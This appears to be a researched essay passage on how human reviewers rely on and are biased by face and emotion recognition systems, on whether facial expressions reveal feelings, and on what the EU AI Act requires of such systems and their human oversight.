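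In practice, reviewers often know what the system has decided, and this influences them. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) had 376 volunteers rate how similar two faces were. A label showing an earlier decision shifted the ratings, whether the volunteers believed the decision came from a computer or a person. The influence can be stronger when the faces are harder to compare, as Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found with masked faces in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*.

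In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) measured how much advice from a face recognition system helps people match faces. They showed 129 people 78 pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds each. Participants gave an answer, saw a simulated system's decision and then answered again. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

The system's advice raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, but participants would have scored 92.3% if they had copied it every time. They overruled many of its correct decisions, and on the six pairs it got wrong, they were less accurate after seeing its decision than before. Those who had said they were guessing switched to the wrong answer 33% of the time, compared with 7% for those who had been certain.

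The faces disappeared before participants gave their first answer and did not return, so nobody could look again when the system disagreed. A border officer holding a passport can look again, and might correct more errors. However, other experiments have found the same shortfall. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024), people who trusted automation more gained more from the system's advice, but the average participant still did worse than the system alone. A relatively skilled subgroup did gain from working with it. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) studied the realistic case in which impostors are rare, and found that a system can help people notice them but can also bias their decisions.

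Most, if not all, of the participants in Hua and colleagues' experiment were novices. In *Unlocking the power of partnership*, Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025) used ratings of 84 face pairs that 73 people, including 27 forensic face examiners, had already made independently. The researchers averaged each person's ratings with the similarity scores of VGG-Face, an algorithm from 2015, but did not show the examiners an algorithm's decisions.

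The network alone had an area under the ROC curve of 0.947. Combining it with each person by averaging raised the mean area to 0.962, but about a quarter of the combinations did worse than the network alone. Combining generally helped if the person's own area was no more than 0.092 below the network's. When Phillips and colleagues used the network alone wherever the person fell below that limit, the mean area rose to 0.969.

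An agency could copy this method by having its staff record their answers before they see the system's, but it would first have to test each staff member. It would also need its own limit, because in a second test, with 184 people and a different network, the limit was 0.188, twice the limit in the first test. The published gains are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the same answers to choose each limit and measure its benefit.

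### How a biased classifier changes people's judgement

People can also pick up a system's bias and apply it to new faces. In the main experiment of Glickman and Sharot (2024), *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. The faces came from 50 morphs ranging from sad to happy. Exactly half of the groups were sadder than the midpoint, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

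Glickman and Sharot then trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers. It classified 65% of new groups as "more sad", a bias of 15 percentage points, compared with 3 in the human answers. The bias grew largely because the human answers were inconsistent. If nothing in the images predicts the label, a network is most accurate when it gives every image the more common label. When they used random labels, 53% of them "more sad", the network classified every group as sad. When they used correct labels and switched only 3% of them to create the same bias, the network's bias stayed at 3 points.

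New participants judged 300 groups of faces with a partner. They gave their own answer, saw the partner's answer and could then change theirs. Four sets of 50 people had different partners, and the researchers misled two of the sets about who their partner was.

| Partner | What participants believed | First answers "more sad", first to last block | Changed their answer when the partner disagreed |
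|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 50.7% to 61.4% | 33% |
| AI | person | 50.5% to 55.3% | 17% |
| People | AI | 49.0% to 54.6% | 32% |
| People | people | no reliable change (average 51.5%) | 11% |

The third column matters most for human oversight. Participants gave these answers before they saw the partner's judgement of that group, so they were not copying it. They had learned to see faces as sadder, or at least to call them sad more often. Both the AI's stronger bias and the belief that the partner was an AI contributed to the change.

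The task probably made people easy to influence, because the faces appeared briefly and the average of 12 expressions is hard to judge. A classifier may have less influence on someone who can study one clear face without a time limit. The participants also saw their partner's answers throughout, so the figures don't measure how long the bias lasts after people stop seeing the AI's answers.

A second experiment with 120 people suggests that reviewers may not notice the influence. Participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were going right, with help from simple algorithms. One algorithm overestimated by about 25 points, and people's estimates rose by about 2 points. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. These two effects were equally large relative to the variation between people, but participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced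 them more.

The effect extends beyond sadness and dots. *Unconscious Other's Impression Changer* (2022) reports that viewing biased estimates of other people's emotions shifted viewers' impressions of those people in the direction of the bias. Many of the networks Ying and colleagues tested labelled faces negative unless they were clearly smiling, and someone who reviewed such a network's output every day might start to do the same. An employer could check for this by periodically showing reviewers a sad-to-happy continuum without the classifier's answers and measuring whether their point of subjective equality has shifted.

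### Everyday faces

Thresholds measured on morphs may not predict performance on everyday faces. Morphs usually weaken one posed expression evenly on a face looking at the camera. Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori argue in *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?* (2023) that real expressions are more nuanced than posed ones, involve movement of the whole body and depend on context. A classifier that recognises a standard scowl at 40% intensity may therefore miss a stronger display of anger from someone who presses their lips together and looks away.

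FACET's much lower accuracy on spontaneous clips than on posed ones supports this concern. A morph threshold is therefore more useful as a warning than as a guarantee. If a classifier cannot recognise 40% anger on a sharp, front-facing portrait, it is unlikely to do better on an equally faint expression in poor light. Software that analyses video could be an exception, because movement makes weak expressions easier for people to name. A good result on morphs shows only that the classifier can recognise faint expressions when nothing else makes them hard to recognise.

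To test whether a threshold measured on morphs applies to everyday faces, people could name the expression in each kind of face and rate its intensity from 0 to 10. The experimenter would then plot the classifier's accuracy against the ratings, separately for morphs and everyday faces. If accuracy crossed 75% at a rating of 4 on both curves, the morph threshold would be a good guide for everyday faces in that setting. If accuracy stayed at 40% even for everyday faces rated 9, something other than faintness would be causing the failures, and the operator should not quote an intensity threshold.

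### From a displayed expression to a feeling

A failure threshold describes when a system recognises a displayed expression, but it cannot justify the claim that a person feels angry. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues accept that people scowl when angry, or smile when happy, more often than chance. But people also express anger in many other ways, and they scowl when they are not angry. These expressions vary with culture, situation and individual, so the paper argues that nobody can reliably infer a feeling from facial movements alone.

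The argument depends on reliability, which is how often a feeling comes with a particular expression, and specificity, which is how rarely that expression occurs without the feeling. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* tests both with photographs of actors who posed in response to detailed scenarios. Of 13 kinds of emotion, only fear, happiness and surprise came with facial movements that were even moderately reliable and specific. Viewers' judgements also changed when they knew the scenario. The photographs show how actors portray feelings rather than what faces do when people have them.

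Barrett's critique also concerns the people who judge faces. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* (2020) reports two studies in northern Tanzania that found little evidence that people everywhere see the same emotions in faces. If that is right, the label treated as correct for a morph depends partly on who chose it.

Defenders of expression reading reply that much of the variation is meaningful and that researchers miss it when they look for six fixed poses. *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* (Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues, 2019) describes one alternative, appraisal theory, in which separate parts of an expression come from a person's successive evaluations of an event, such as whether it is unexpected or unpleasant. Two angry people could then look different because they evaluated the event differently, and an observer could still work out the emotion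 from the parts.

The best large-scale evidence against the view that faces carry almost no information about feelings comes from *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*. It analyses 45,231 videos of people's reactions from North America, Europe and Japan, and identifies 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences. However, a pattern found across thousands of people can still be a weak basis for judging one person.

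Both sides can be right, as an invented example shows. Suppose that someone is angry 10% of the time, and scowls in 30% of angry moments and 5% of other moments. The probability that a scowl means anger is

$\frac{0.10 \times 0.30}{0.10 \times 0.30 + 0.90 \times 0.05} = 0.40$

A scowl therefore makes anger four times as likely as usual, but concluding "angry" from every scowl will be wrong 60% of the time. A classifier that detected every scowl would make the same mistakes and would also miss the 70% of angry moments without a scowl. Lowering its failure threshold would not help. Context can matter more than the classifier. If the person is in a heated argument and is angry half the time, the probability that a scowl means anger rises to 86%.

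The evidence better supports Barrett and colleagues' doubts about judging an individual's emotion from the face alone. Their opponents have a good case that faces contain useful information, especially when combined with movement, voice and context. A cautious system would report "scowl detected" and let someone who knows the situation infer what the person feels.

### What European law requires

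EU law makes a similar distinction. The AI Act, adopted in 2024 and listed as in force on EUR-Lex, defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from biometric data. An explanatory note in the Act excludes software that merely detects an obvious expression, such as a smile, unless someone uses it to infer an emotion. A camera that counts smiles might not meet this definition, but it would if a shop used the smiles to estimate how satisfied its customers were.

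Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A lower failure threshold would not make a banned use legal. Another explanatory note gives reasons for the ban that are close to those of Barrett and colleagues, including limited reliability, a lack of specificity and variation between cultures and situations.

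Emotion recognition is generally a high-risk use in other settings, but the detailed duties for such systems do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, states that delays in preparing technical standards and national oversight had made compliance harder than expected. According to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, the duties for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act will apply from 2 December 2027. The law firm Paul, Weiss lists emotion recognition among those uses.

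The National Law Review reports that since 2 August 2026 organisations have had to notify people about emotion recognition systems. AKOS lists two new bans that begin on 2 December 2026, but these concern sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material.

No article of the Act specifically requires testing by expression intensity. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to test them against measures and probability thresholds they define in advance. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the instructions for use must state. A provider could apparently meet these requirements using average accuracy on strong, posed faces. However, Article 13 also requires the instructions to describe known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect accuracy. A provider that knows its system fails below 40% intensity would struggle to justify leaving this out.

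Future standards could be more specific. Providers will also need a plan for monitoring high-risk systems after sale. The European Commission must publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, according to the law firm Steptoe. The plan could include regular samples of faces that people have rated for intensity, so that the provider notices if customers use the system on weaker expressions than it was tested on.

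Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much. For systems that identify people at a distance, at least two competent people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. If two reviewers each accepted 21% of false matches, as in the strictest condition tested by Edakoth and colleagues, and their errors were independent, both would accept about 4%. The real figure would probably be higher, because lookalikes who fool one reviewer are likely to fool the other. Edakoth and colleagues point out that ISO/IEC 19795, the main series of biometric testing standards, does not cover human review, so a system can pass a standard accuracy test without anyone measuring how well its reviewers catch errors.
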